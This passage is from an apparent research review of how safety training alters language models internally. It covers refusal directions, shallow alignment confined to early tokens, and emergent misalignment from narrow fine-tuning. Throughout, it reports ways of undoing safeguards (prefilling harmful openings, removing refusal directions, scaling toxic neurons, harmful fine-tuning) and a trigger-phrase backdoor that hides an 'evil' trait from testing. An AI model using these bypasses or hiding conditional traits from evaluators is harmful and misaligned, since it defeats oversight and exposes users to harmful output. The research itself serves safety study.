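Particular attacks may also leave different traces if the same model is pretrained again with a different random seed. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 75 small base models the same safety training, twice each, and measured how often each jailbreak prompt worked. Success rates correlated at 0.984 between two safety-trained versions of the same base model. The correlation was 0.811 between versions of base models pretrained on the same data with different random seeds, and different data lowered it only slightly further, to 0.779. Nearly all studies of harm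 directions use one base model per family, so their findings about which attacks hide harm from the model may depend partly on chance in pretraining.

### More than one direction for harm

Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary across risk categories more than refusal directions do, so referring to a single harmfulness direction is a simplification. The consistency of refusal directions fits the finding that safety refusals resemble one another more than they resemble other refusals. The variation in harmfulness directions suggests that a probe trained mostly on weapons, for example, could miss a change in how a model represents fraud.

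Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, including employment scams, racial hate and weapons, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then removed each probe's direction from the hidden states and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes were still highly accurate, so a single linear probe had not captured all the information about a kind of harm, and removing its direction had not erased that information.

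The 55 original directions were nevertheless much alike. To measure this, Shah and colleagues stacked them into a matrix and counted how many singular values (the strengths of its independent directions) it took to account for 95% of the total squared strength:

K = the smallest m for which (σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95

K was 1 in all but one layer, so the probes nearly shared one direction. The refitted probes nearly shared a second direction, though less closely. This model appears to represent harm along one dominant direction and at least one orthogonal direction that carries much of the same information.

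Some of that agreement may come from the experimental design. Each probe used only ten harmful prompts, and the harmless prompts always came from Alpaca, so part of the shared direction may represent whatever sets Alpaca's prompts apart. Accuracy averaged 90% on held-out data from the same sources but 65% on data from new sources. Words that strongly activated the weapons probe included "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "the", and the probe for data theft responded to the same words.

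Removing all 55 directions barely changed the share of safe responses to harmful requests, which went from 89% to 91%. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the information that their refitted probes had detected in other directions. Alternatively, the model may not have relied on the removed directions to decide what to answer. Steering had a larger effect. Subtracting the dominant direction reduced the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak, from 94% to 50%. Yet when Zhao and colleagues subtracted their harmfulness direction, the model judged a bomb request harmless, which ought to make it less safe. The two teams used different layers, tokens and parts of the network, and Shah and colleagues' method leaves the sign of their dominant direction arbitrary. Steering with a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones can thus have quite different effects.

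## Causal studies of supervised and preference training

Probes can show that a trained model still separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but not how training changed its behaviour. Causal studies alter one part of a model, such as a few neurons or a single hidden state, and check whether the old behaviour returns. Several support the view that safety training leaves harmful abilities in place and changes the model's computation to bypass them. A study of abusive language in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, is an important source of this view.

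### How DPO reduced toxicity in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, worked with GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters. They treated each MLP as a sum of contributions from individual neurons:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, with mᵢ = σ(kᵢ·x)

Each neuron has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. Its activation is mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x), where x is the hidden state and σ is a nonlinear function. The neuron multiplies vᵢ by this activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

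To find neurons that promote toxicity, the researchers trained a linear probe on about 562,000 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe reached 94% accuracy on held-out comments. They then picked the 128 value vectors with the highest cosine similarity to the probe's direction. The tokens these vectors promoted most were mostly swear words, insults and sexual terms. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, subtracting a scaled copy of one of these vectors from the last layer's hidden states cut average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305 on a scale from 0 to 1.

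Next they trained the model with DPO on Wikipedia sentences, each with one ordinary and one toxic continuation. Toxicity fell to 0.208. For example, the trained model continued "You are such a piece of" with "work". Yet the weights hardly changed. Every parameter, including the toxic key and value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value.

A cosine that high is weak evidence that nothing was removed from a whole matrix. Deleting one random direction from a matrix that writes to 1,024 coordinates, as GPT-2 medium's do, removes about a thousandth of the matrix's squared norm and leaves a cosine of about 0.9995. A high cosine is stronger evidence for the toxic value vectors, because deleting the toxic direction from a vector that points partly along it would change the vector noticeably.

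The larger change was in the activations. DPO shifted the hidden states in a fairly consistent direction, away from the regions where they activated the toxic neurons. The shift came from many small changes to value vectors in earlier layers, most of which moved in the opposite direction. This is possible because GPT-2's nonlinear function gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative activation instead of zero. If a neuron's activation is −0.1 and training adds Δ to its value vector, the neuron's contribution to the residual stream changes by −0.1Δ. These changes add up across the 4,096 neurons in each layer.

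Lee and colleagues then undid the effect without retraining the model by multiplying the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO, with no loss of fluency. They concluded that DPO bypasses the capability to write toxic text rather than removing it. They suggested that this happens because the training objective penalises departures from the original model.

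The restoration shows that the toxic value vectors still work, but not that DPO acted mainly by suppressing them, since multiplying a key by ten can make a neuron far more active than it was in the original model. The same probe also guided the generation of the toxic training examples, which may have tied the training unusually closely to the direction the researchers later studied. Toxicity here means abusive wording, so the result concerns a tendency to write a certain kind of text. The study did not test refusal or hazardous knowledge.

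### Most of the effect lies outside the toxic neurons

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the DPO training on GPT-2 medium and three larger models, then tested how much of the effect comes from the toxic neurons. In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO and changed nothing else. This reproduced 24% of DPO's drop in toxicity in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, and about 3% or less in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. It should have reproduced most of the drop if DPO worked by quieting those neurons.

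The rest came from small changes to activations across all the MLP neurons. Between 52% and 58% of neurons ended up contributing less to the toxic direction, and the others contributed more. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, according to whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation is normally positive or negative. Lee and colleagues had considered only neurons with toxic value vectors and positive activations. The table gives average toxicity scores:

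| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | All four groups patched | Activations edited without DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.203 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.216 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.125 |

Patching all four groups was almost certain to work, because together they contain every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell. The last column is better evidence because the researchers used no information from the DPO model to produce it. They chose the 55% of neurons in each group most closely aligned with the toxicity probe and changed their activations by about 1%, down for toxic value vectors and up for those pointing the other way. This matched or beat DPO in all four models, though it somewhat worsened a measure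 of text quality. The researchers had picked the settings to compete with DPO, but the result still shows that very small changes spread across many neurons can have an effect this large.

Lee and colleagues were right that DPO barely changes the weights and that the change is spread out. Yang and colleagues also found cosine similarities of 0.99 between value vectors before and after training. But they disagree with Lee and colleagues about where DPO acts, and reject the idea that the spread-out change works by steering hidden states around a few toxic neurons. They infer that harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked" and that a small disturbance anywhere in the network could bring them back. This inference is reasonable, but their experiments lowered toxicity in models without DPO training and did not restore it in trained ones.

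A change this diffuse can still look simple from the outside. *MetaSteer* (2026) starts from the fact that the gap between the log-probabilities of two candidate tokens is linear in the final hidden state. Moving the state along one particular vector therefore widens the gap fastest, and DPO can be approximated as adding a fixed vector:

h_DPO ≈ h₀ + αd

Adding a vector erases no information at the layer where it is added, which is consistent with the idea of a bypass. But the best vector depends on which two tokens the model is choosing between, so one vector can work for all examples only if those choices are similar. For a full response, the argument is exact only at the first token where the preferred and rejected responses differ.

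### SFT, DPO and unlearning in one setting

Toxicity studies of this kind examine only DPO. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) compared DPO with SFT and unlearning in an artificial language where they controlled what counted as unsafe. Each input combines operators, which stand for tasks such as "design", with text that stands for an object, such as "a bicycle" or "a bomb". Neither part is unsafe by itself, so designing a bomb is unsafe, but designing a bicycle or recounting the history of bombs is safe. A model therefore can't succeed by memorising a list of forbidden words.

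The researchers trained small transformers to carry out the tasks, then trained them to respond to unsafe inputs with a special null token, equivalent to a refusal. SFT only raised the probability of the null token, while DPO and unlearning also lowered the probability of the unsafe response. In this study, unlearning combined ordinary fine-tuning with gradient ascent on unsafe responses, so it targeted the same requests as the other two methods rather than a separate body of facts.

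All three methods made the activations of safe and unsafe inputs form separate clusters, mostly in deeper layers. To measure the separation, the researchers compared each activation a with the average activations μ for the two kinds of input:

τ = ‖a − μ_unsafe‖ − ‖a − μ_safe‖

This measure is positive when an activation is closer to the safe average and negative when it is closer to the unsafe average. DPO and unlearning separated the safe and unsafe clusters more than SFT did, and DPO separated them more at a higher learning rate. DPO and unlearning also made the models less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs and harder to jailbreak.

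Jain and colleagues next looked at the change in the weights, ΔW, in the MLPs of the last two blocks. A simplified case with a rank-one change shows what they found. If ΔW = uvᵀ, then for an input a the layer computes

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + u(vᵀa)

The vector v determines which inputs trigger the change, and u determines what the change adds. In the trained models, unsafe inputs strongly activated the directions corresponding to v, while safe inputs hardly activated them. The directions corresponding to u were nearly at right angles to everything the original layer could output, much more so than after ordinary fine-tuning. Safety training had added a new component to unsafe inputs and left safe inputs almost unchanged. In the simplified case, projecting out u recovers the original output Wa in full. The refusal experiments do the same in real models by projecting out a whole direction.

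To test whether the weight change ΔW causes the refusals, they scaled it by a factor α, using weights W + αΔW. Raising α from 0 to above 1 increased the separation, with little effect on safe inputs. For SFT, the weakest of the three methods, raising α above 1 made the model more resistant to jailbreaks without further training. SFT was therefore weaker partly because its weight change was too small, and the ranking of the methods may partly reflect how much each one changed the weights.

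The separation may also reflect an upcoming refusal rather than recognition of harm. The researchers averaged activations over positions where the model was producing its output, and unsafe inputs all lead to the same null token. Zhao and colleagues found that clusters at the last token of a prompt reflect upcoming refusal in real chat models. Both explanations fit the finding that successful jailbreaks had activations close to those of safe inputs and hardly triggered ΔW. The strongest type of jailbreak succeeded 97.2% of the time against the DPO model trained at the higher learning rate, and the weakest 31.5%.

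Comparisons of the Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B base models with their chat versions showed similar clusters. The chat versions had gone through several kinds of training, so these comparisons can confirm the pattern but not the ranking.

The ranking seems to conflict with the finding of Wang and colleagues that SFT turned the geometry behind a behaviour much further than DPO did, but the two studies used different measures. Wang and colleagues measured how far training moved a representation from its starting point, while Jain and colleagues measured how far apart training pushed two classes of input. A method can push the classes far apart while moving the representation only a little, by stretching the hidden states along a direction that already separates the classes.

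### Facts and truth are kept, refusal changes

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) asked which of a model's internal mechanisms persist through all of post-training. They compared the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with versions given only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and with the final instruct versions.

The researchers tested knowledge by having the model judge pairs of statements true or false, such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". They patched one hidden state from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one. If the answer moves towards "TRUE", the hidden state at that layer and token carries information the model uses to judge the statement. Repeating this for every layer and token shows where this information affects the answer.

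The maps had peaks at the city, the country and the last token, and they barely changed with training. Across seven sets of statements, Llama's base maps correlated with its instruct maps at 0.981 to 0.998 and with its SFT maps at 0.979 to 0.998. Mistral's correlations were similar, at 0.968 or higher, except for −0.08 on negated Spanish translations after SFT. The Mistral SFT model tended to call false statements in that set true even without patching, so there was no effect for the test to detect.

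These correlations slightly overstate how well the maps match. The researchers scaled each map and set everything in the lower half of its range to zero, so much of the agreement is about which locations don't matter. At individual locations, the scaled values still differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The maps also show only where information has an effect, so they can't establish whether the model still encodes it in the same way.

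To test the encoding, Du and colleagues patched hidden states between base and trained models. States from the base model nearly always worked in the trained models, but states from the trained models often failed in the base model. They conclude that training keeps the old representations usable and adds new ones. The asymmetry supports this, because patching would probably have failed in both directions if training had only rotated the representation.

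The direction that separates true statements from false ones also remained after training. A frozen probe from the Llama base model classified the instruct model's hidden states about as well as the instruct model's own probe, with differences between −2.3 and +3.8 percentage points. Steering with the base model's direction flipped the trained models' judgements about as effectively as steering with their own directions.

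Refusal was different. The researchers computed a refusal direction for each Llama model from harmful and harmless instructions, using the method of Arditi and colleagues. The base model's direction had a very low cosine with the other two. They then removed directions to prevent refusals of harmful requests and added them to cause refusals of harmless ones:

| Llama-3.1-8B version | Harmful refused, no steering | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless refused, own direction added | Base direction added |
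|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 21% | 17% | 17% | 59% | 59% |
| SFT | 99% | 79% | 99% | 100% | 85% |
| Instruct | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |

Removing the base direction had almost no effect on refusals in either trained model. But adding it was effective at inducing refusals in the SFT model, so SFT had not completely broken the link between that direction and refusal. The SFT direction had more effect than the base direction in the instruct model, where removing it cut refusals of harmful requests to 36%. The refusal mechanism appears to have changed in stages, with a large part of the change coming after SFT.

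A base model refuses few harmful requests, so its "refusal direction" may mostly capture how the content of harmful instructions differs from that of harmless ones. If so, comparing it with an instruct model's direction compares two different things. This would explain why the cosine between them is so low, since Zhao and colleagues found the directions for harmfulness and refusal to be nearly at right angles in Llama 2.

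These experiments test only harmless facts: element symbols, animal classes, the countries of cities and inventors, Spanish words, the sizes of numbers and assorted scientific facts. One set came from the SFT training data, but none came from material that safety training is meant to suppress. The experiments therefore don't test whether hazardous knowledge also survives, though their results make it plausible, since nothing in ordinary safety training obviously singles out such knowledge for removal.

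### Safety training and the first few tokens

A model might keep its harmful abilities because safety training mostly affects how its answers begin. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical extreme in which training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but leaves every later token certain once the first is in place. The whole answer then has zero probability, but anyone who can supply the first token gets the rest.

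The researchers first showed that this shortcut is available. Without safety training, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 test requests, and Gemma-7B to 85.4%. When the researchers forced the answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Base models have already learned that text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training only has to teach them to start with a refusal.

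To see whether real training takes the shortcut, they fed harmful answers to the base and chat versions of each model and compared their next-token probabilities at each position. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference:

KL = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

where p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities that the chat and base models give to token y. It is zero when the two models agree completely. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat models predicted its continuation much as the base models did.

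Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never answered harmful requests harmfully on its own, but when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued the answer 42.1% of the time. With forty tokens, the rate was 57.0%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changed the probabilities of the early tokens most. In one test, fine-tuning on 100 such examples raised the chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. The rate rose only to 4.6% when a penalty kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values.

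Qi and colleagues suggest that the cause is the training data. People who write example answers don't start refusing halfway through a set of instructions. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for what would follow. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a more general explanation. If a model strongly tends to continue as it began, the probabilities of later tokens respond only weakly to changes in the weights. Gradient descent then mainly changes the probabilities of early tokens, whatever the training objective.

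Further fine-tuning can extend the effect to later tokens. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on 256 examples, many of which began with part of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. This raised the KL divergence at later tokens, and harmful continuations fell to between 2.8% and 4.5% when the model was given five to forty harmful tokens. The model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

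More recent training methods also affect tokens beyond the opening of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a version that presents training data in stages. Between token positions 20 and 100 of unsafe answers, the staged version suppressed tokens 2.7 times as strongly on average (9.0 against 3.3). *SAVeR²* (2026), which rewards a model for reasoning about safety, reports high KL divergence throughout the model's responses to safety prompts and low KL divergence on general prompts.

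*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request and commit to a decision before replying. The divergence is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. Overwriting the decision makes the reply correspondingly safer or less safe, which shows that the reply depends on the decision. *ShallowDefend* still describes current safety training as shallow in general, but it bases this on work by Qi and colleagues on models from 2023 and 2024.

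### Depth in tokens and depth in layers

Depth in tokens is different from depth in layers. Qi and colleagues measured how far into an answer training changes the output, whereas similarity studies measure which layers change while the model processes a given token. A change confined to the last layer could lower the probability of harmful words throughout a long answer, and a change to the first layer could affect only the opening word. DPO's small changes to neurons throughout GPT-2's layers could therefore have an effect that fades after a few tokens.

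KL divergence compares outputs, so it can't show whether two models represent a harmful answer in the same way. Partway through harmful answers, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the template tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn and applied probes to the hidden states at those tokens. These states separated harmful from harmless text more clearly as the harmful answer grew longer. Hidden states at the last token the model had written gave a much weaker signal. Information that an answer is harmful can therefore become easier to extract even as the model continues the answer, but a probe applied only to the answer's own tokens could miss it.

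### Reinforcement learning compared with SFT

DPO and reinforcement learning may change a model's internals differently, though DPO is often treated as a stand-in because both learn from better and worse responses. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used a form of patching to estimate how strongly the connections between a model's components affect its output. Two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, changed these connections consistently across models, while DPO's changes were weaker or inconsistent. Results about DPO may therefore not carry over to models trained with RLHF.

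Causal evidence nonetheless suggests that reinforcement learning mostly draws on abilities a model already has. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters through training on mathematics. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that decomposes hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at once. About ten features accounted for most of the change, which was almost five times as large at layer 27 as at layer 6. The features that grew stronger mostly marked arithmetic symbols, line breaks and new steps in the working.

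The researchers then added the strengthened features to the original model as a steering vector. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, so the vector had mainly reproduced the habit of using the required format. In a related Qwen model, 29 problems went from wrong to right after training, and the original model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. But training for another 2,000 steps raised accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training can improve more than formatting.

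*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* found that SFT creates and suppresses many more features than reinforcement learning does. It also tested whether the features strengthened by reinforcement learning affect the model's answers, using questions that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right, on subjects outside the mathematics used for training. Switching off 50 features in one trained model and 16 in another made them fail between 14% and 46% of these questions, depending on the subject and model. Amplifying the same features in the base models made them answer between 12.5% and 55.6% of the questions correctly.

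The second result is weaker than it looks because the base models had answered all of these questions wrong and most were multiple choice, so even a random change of answer would correct some of them. The first result doesn't have this problem in the same form, although switching off any set of active features might do some damage. Neither experiment involved safety, and rewards for correct answers differ from rewards for answers that people prefer.

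### Beyond toxicity and small models

Lee and colleagues' restoration experiment covers one behaviour in one small model. The best evidence that the same holds for harmful requests in larger models comes from experiments that remove refusals. Arditi and colleagues removed a single direction from chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, and the models began to give harmful answers. Yang and colleagues cite a similar result by Wei and colleagues, who undid safety training by deleting the 3% of a model's parameters chosen for their role in safety. Deleting parameters or projecting out a direction cannot teach a model anything, so the models must already have had what they needed to write those answers.

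Prefilled answers support the same conclusion, but the evidence is less clear because the prefilled tokens supply some of the content. When Llama-2-7B-Chat continues a harmful answer from its first five tokens, those tokens contain far too little to account for a full set of instructions. With forty tokens, the model has more to copy and extend.

These tests support the claim that ordinary safety training leaves a model's ability to comply with harmful requests intact. They are weaker evidence of how much the models know, because the researchers graded whether an answer was harmful, and a harmful answer can still get the chemistry wrong.

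## Studies of fine-tuning that shifts general character traits

Fine-tuning can give a model a tendency to answer ordinary questions maliciously, even when nobody has asked for anything harmful. In emergent misalignment, training on bad answers in one narrow area makes a model misbehave in many unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered this when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model began recommending crimes in conversations unrelated to programming.

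Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in 6% on 48 preregistered questions. The effect largely disappeared when the requests presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code itself matters less than what it implies about whoever wrote it.

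This tendency differs from a failure to refuse. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also ran their misaligned models on a standard jailbreak test. Although the models gave harmful answers to harmless questions, their responses to harmful questions changed little.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on wrong car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. A version of GPT-4o without safety training also became misaligned, so the effect is not simply a loss of safety training.

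To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each hidden state h as a sum of feature directions:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the fixed direction of feature i, and fᵢ is that feature's activity at the token. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. This autoencoder had 2.1 million features and covered GPT-4o's middle layer.

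Wang and colleagues ran the model on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning and calculated the change in each feature's average activity. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

The strongest of the ten, called the "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on role-play jailbreak prompts. Several of the others activate on sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in this feature's activation alone distinguished every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.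 The increase was already noticeable when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the models still scored zero for misalignment.

A little more training reversed most of the effect. Training the insecure-code model for 35 steps on about 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%, and 35 steps on correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so retraining in another subject can remove the broad misalignment while leaving more of the narrow habit.

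Such quick recoveries can depend on superficial features of the data. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. Just 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and more risky advice then failed to misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. With the lengths matched, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model a second time. This does not refute the GPT-4o experiment, which used different data, but it is a reason to check answer length before concluding that a trait is easy to reverse.

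### Persona vectors and what they predict

The sparse autoencoder directions were found by comparing models before and after training, whereas persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced, come from prompts. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as evil, and then to show its opposite. A second model scores the responses, and the researchers discard any that are incoherent or fail to follow the prompt. The persona vector is the model's mean activation over the remaining responses that show the trait, minus its mean activation over those that show the opposite.

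The vector v can be used for steering and for screening training data. A response's projection onto v is v̂ᵀh̄, where v̂ is v scaled to length one and h̄ is the response's average hidden state. Training on responses that project further along v̂ than the model's usual responses should push the model towards the trait.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, examined this link in Qwen2.5-14B. They had GPT-5 answer health questions as an "evil assistant" and fine-tuned Qwen on the answers. For comparison, they fine-tuned it on the wrong but not openly malicious health advice from the OpenAI study. Training examples that moved hidden states further along the evil vector were associated with stronger evil behaviour after training, and the evil answers moved hidden states much further than the wrong advice did.

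This is weaker than a forecast, because Su and colleagues could calculate the movement only after training, by comparing the fine-tuned model with the original. It is also unsurprising that a model trained on openly evil answers becomes evil. Training on the wrong advice is closer to the original puzzle, but it produced almost no misalignment in their models, although it had clearly misaligned GPT-4o.

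In a second experiment, Su and colleagues made the trait conditional by training a model on 500 evil answers to prompts containing a trigger phrase and 500 ordinary answers to prompts without it. The trigger moved the model's hidden states sharply along the evil vector and made its answers evil. Without the trigger, both stayed near their original levels, so a test that never includes the trigger would miss the trait. Su and colleagues describe all this evidence as correlational because they measured movement along the vector without intervening on it.

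### Moving a direction that was already there

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable persona vectors within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3 7B's pretraining. Vectors extracted before any instruction training still steered the finished chat model. The evil and sycophancy vectors became less effective mainly at the DPO stage, so preference training seems to have weakened these traits without erasing their directions.

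Nadaf tested more directly whether fine-tuning uses a direction that already exists. Evil and harmless responses contain different words, so a persona vector may capture the words as well as the persona. Nadaf therefore ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical responses twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the same speaker as careful. The differences in hidden states gave a small set of directions, or subspace, for each of four subjects. These subspaces overlapped by an average of 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 expected by chance.

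These results all came from a model that had not yet been fine-tuned on bad advice. Adding the shared persona directions to its hidden states produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, while adding a random vector of the same size produced none. Fine-tuning on bad advice produced misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When Nadaf removed the persona directions throughout fine-tuning, the rate fell to 0.0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. However, the model trained without the persona directions also failed to learn the bad advice, which may be why it did not become broadly misaligned.

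Nadaf also stopped the matrices that write to the residual stream from changing along these directions during training. Misalignment was still 26.6%, compared with 26.7% for unrestricted training of the same matrices. This is probably because the original weights can already write along the persona directions, so fine-tuning only has to change the hidden states those weights receive. If so, a search for new persona content in the weights could find very little, even in a badly misaligned model.

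Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, turned the effect of fine-tuning into a steering vector. They trained four small models on advice that was right in context, such as telling researchers to keep their data. The models then gave similar advice about app users' private data. Across the four models, the share of misaligned answers about privacy rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%.

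Bakman and colleagues measured how training changed the hidden state of each training question's last token, and averaged these changes at each layer. They then added a multiple of each layer's average to the hidden state of every token of the test questions in the original model, without changing its weights. This induced significantly more misalignment than adding a random vector did. Applying the same shift to every token at a given layer was enough to reproduce part of the behaviour on questions outside the training set.

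The experiment concerns a narrow habit rather than a general character trait. Models trained on one subject mostly stayed well behaved on the others, and the misalignment directions for the three subjects tested were nearly at right angles to each other. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can act like steering, but it doesn't provide evidence for a common "evil" direction.

Prompts and steering can also substitute for each other on traits like these. Heyman and Vandeputte found that steering outperformed trait prompts in two of three models, even when they kept the strength of their trained steering vectors fixed. This finding and Nadaf's results support the view that prompting, SFT and steering can all move a model along trait directions it already had.

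### How much one direction explains

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the OpenAI analysis on four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, adding a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Only about a fifth of the candidate features had such an effect in any of the models, and the features that fine-tuning increased most were not the most effective for steering.

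Removing a direction from a misaligned model is a better test of how much the fine-tuned behaviour depends on it. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, removed one from a model trained on bad medical advice. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, traced a misalignment direction to five attention heads and replaced their outputs with those of the original model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tried to repair a misaligned model by steering it towards honesty.

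| Source | Model and training data | Intervention after training | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drake and Eberstadt | Qwen2.5-32B, medical | Remove persona direction in some layers | 21.4% | 9.8% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Qwen2.5-32B, medical | Remove it in all layers | 21.4% | 3.1%, less coherent |
| Haseeb and Tahir | Qwen2.5-3B, medical | Restore five heads | 38.9% | 22.9% |
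| Haseeb and Tahir | Qwen2.5-3B, financial | Restore five heads | 50.7% | 12.5% |
| Haseeb and Tahir | Qwen2.5-3B, extreme sports | Restore five heads | 41.7% | 11.1% |
| *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* | Llama-3.3-70B, financial | Steer towards honesty, two methods | 40.7% | 24.2% and 20.8% |
| Vetter and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, three datasets | Subtract one feature | 16.7–27.5% | about 1% |

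These studies used different questions and judges, so small differences between rows mean little. The last row also isn't directly comparable with the others, because subtracting a feature can push its level below where it was before fine-tuning, which may override other causes of misalignment. Removing a direction or restoring the original heads can't overshoot in this way, and both left some misalignment. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from a model that was already misaligned, misalignment fell by only 36% (95% interval 17% to 52%). *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found the same asymmetry in artificial tasks, where one direction could induce misalignment but only partly reverse it.

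Part of the remainder comes from differences between datasets. Drake and Eberstadt compared the directions produced by fine-tuning on insecure code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice. After they rescaled the hidden states to keep a few high-variance directions from dominating the comparison, the cosine between the code and medical directions was 0.27, and the other pairs scored between 0.03 and 0.12. Repeated training runs on insecure code gave directions with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so random variation between runs can't account for the low scores. The scores do depend heavily on the rescaling. Without it, the cosine between the financial and sports directions was 0.57 rather than 0.04. Bakman and colleagues cite earlier work that found cosines above 0.8 between misalignment directions from different datasets.

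Behaviour varies too. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors. No single feature reproduced the mix of bad behaviour in any fine-tuned model. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) likewise found distinct personas in versions of Qwen2.5-32B trained on different datasets.

The training method also affects whether a model moves towards the persona. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. After LoRA, 3.4% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. The shift in hidden states had a cosine of +0.17 with the persona direction for the smallest LoRA update, and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small update cannot build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so it strengthens a persona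 that would write such code anyway. But full fine-tuning is not a general safeguard, because it caused broad misalignment, at about 22%, when the training data was bad medical advice.

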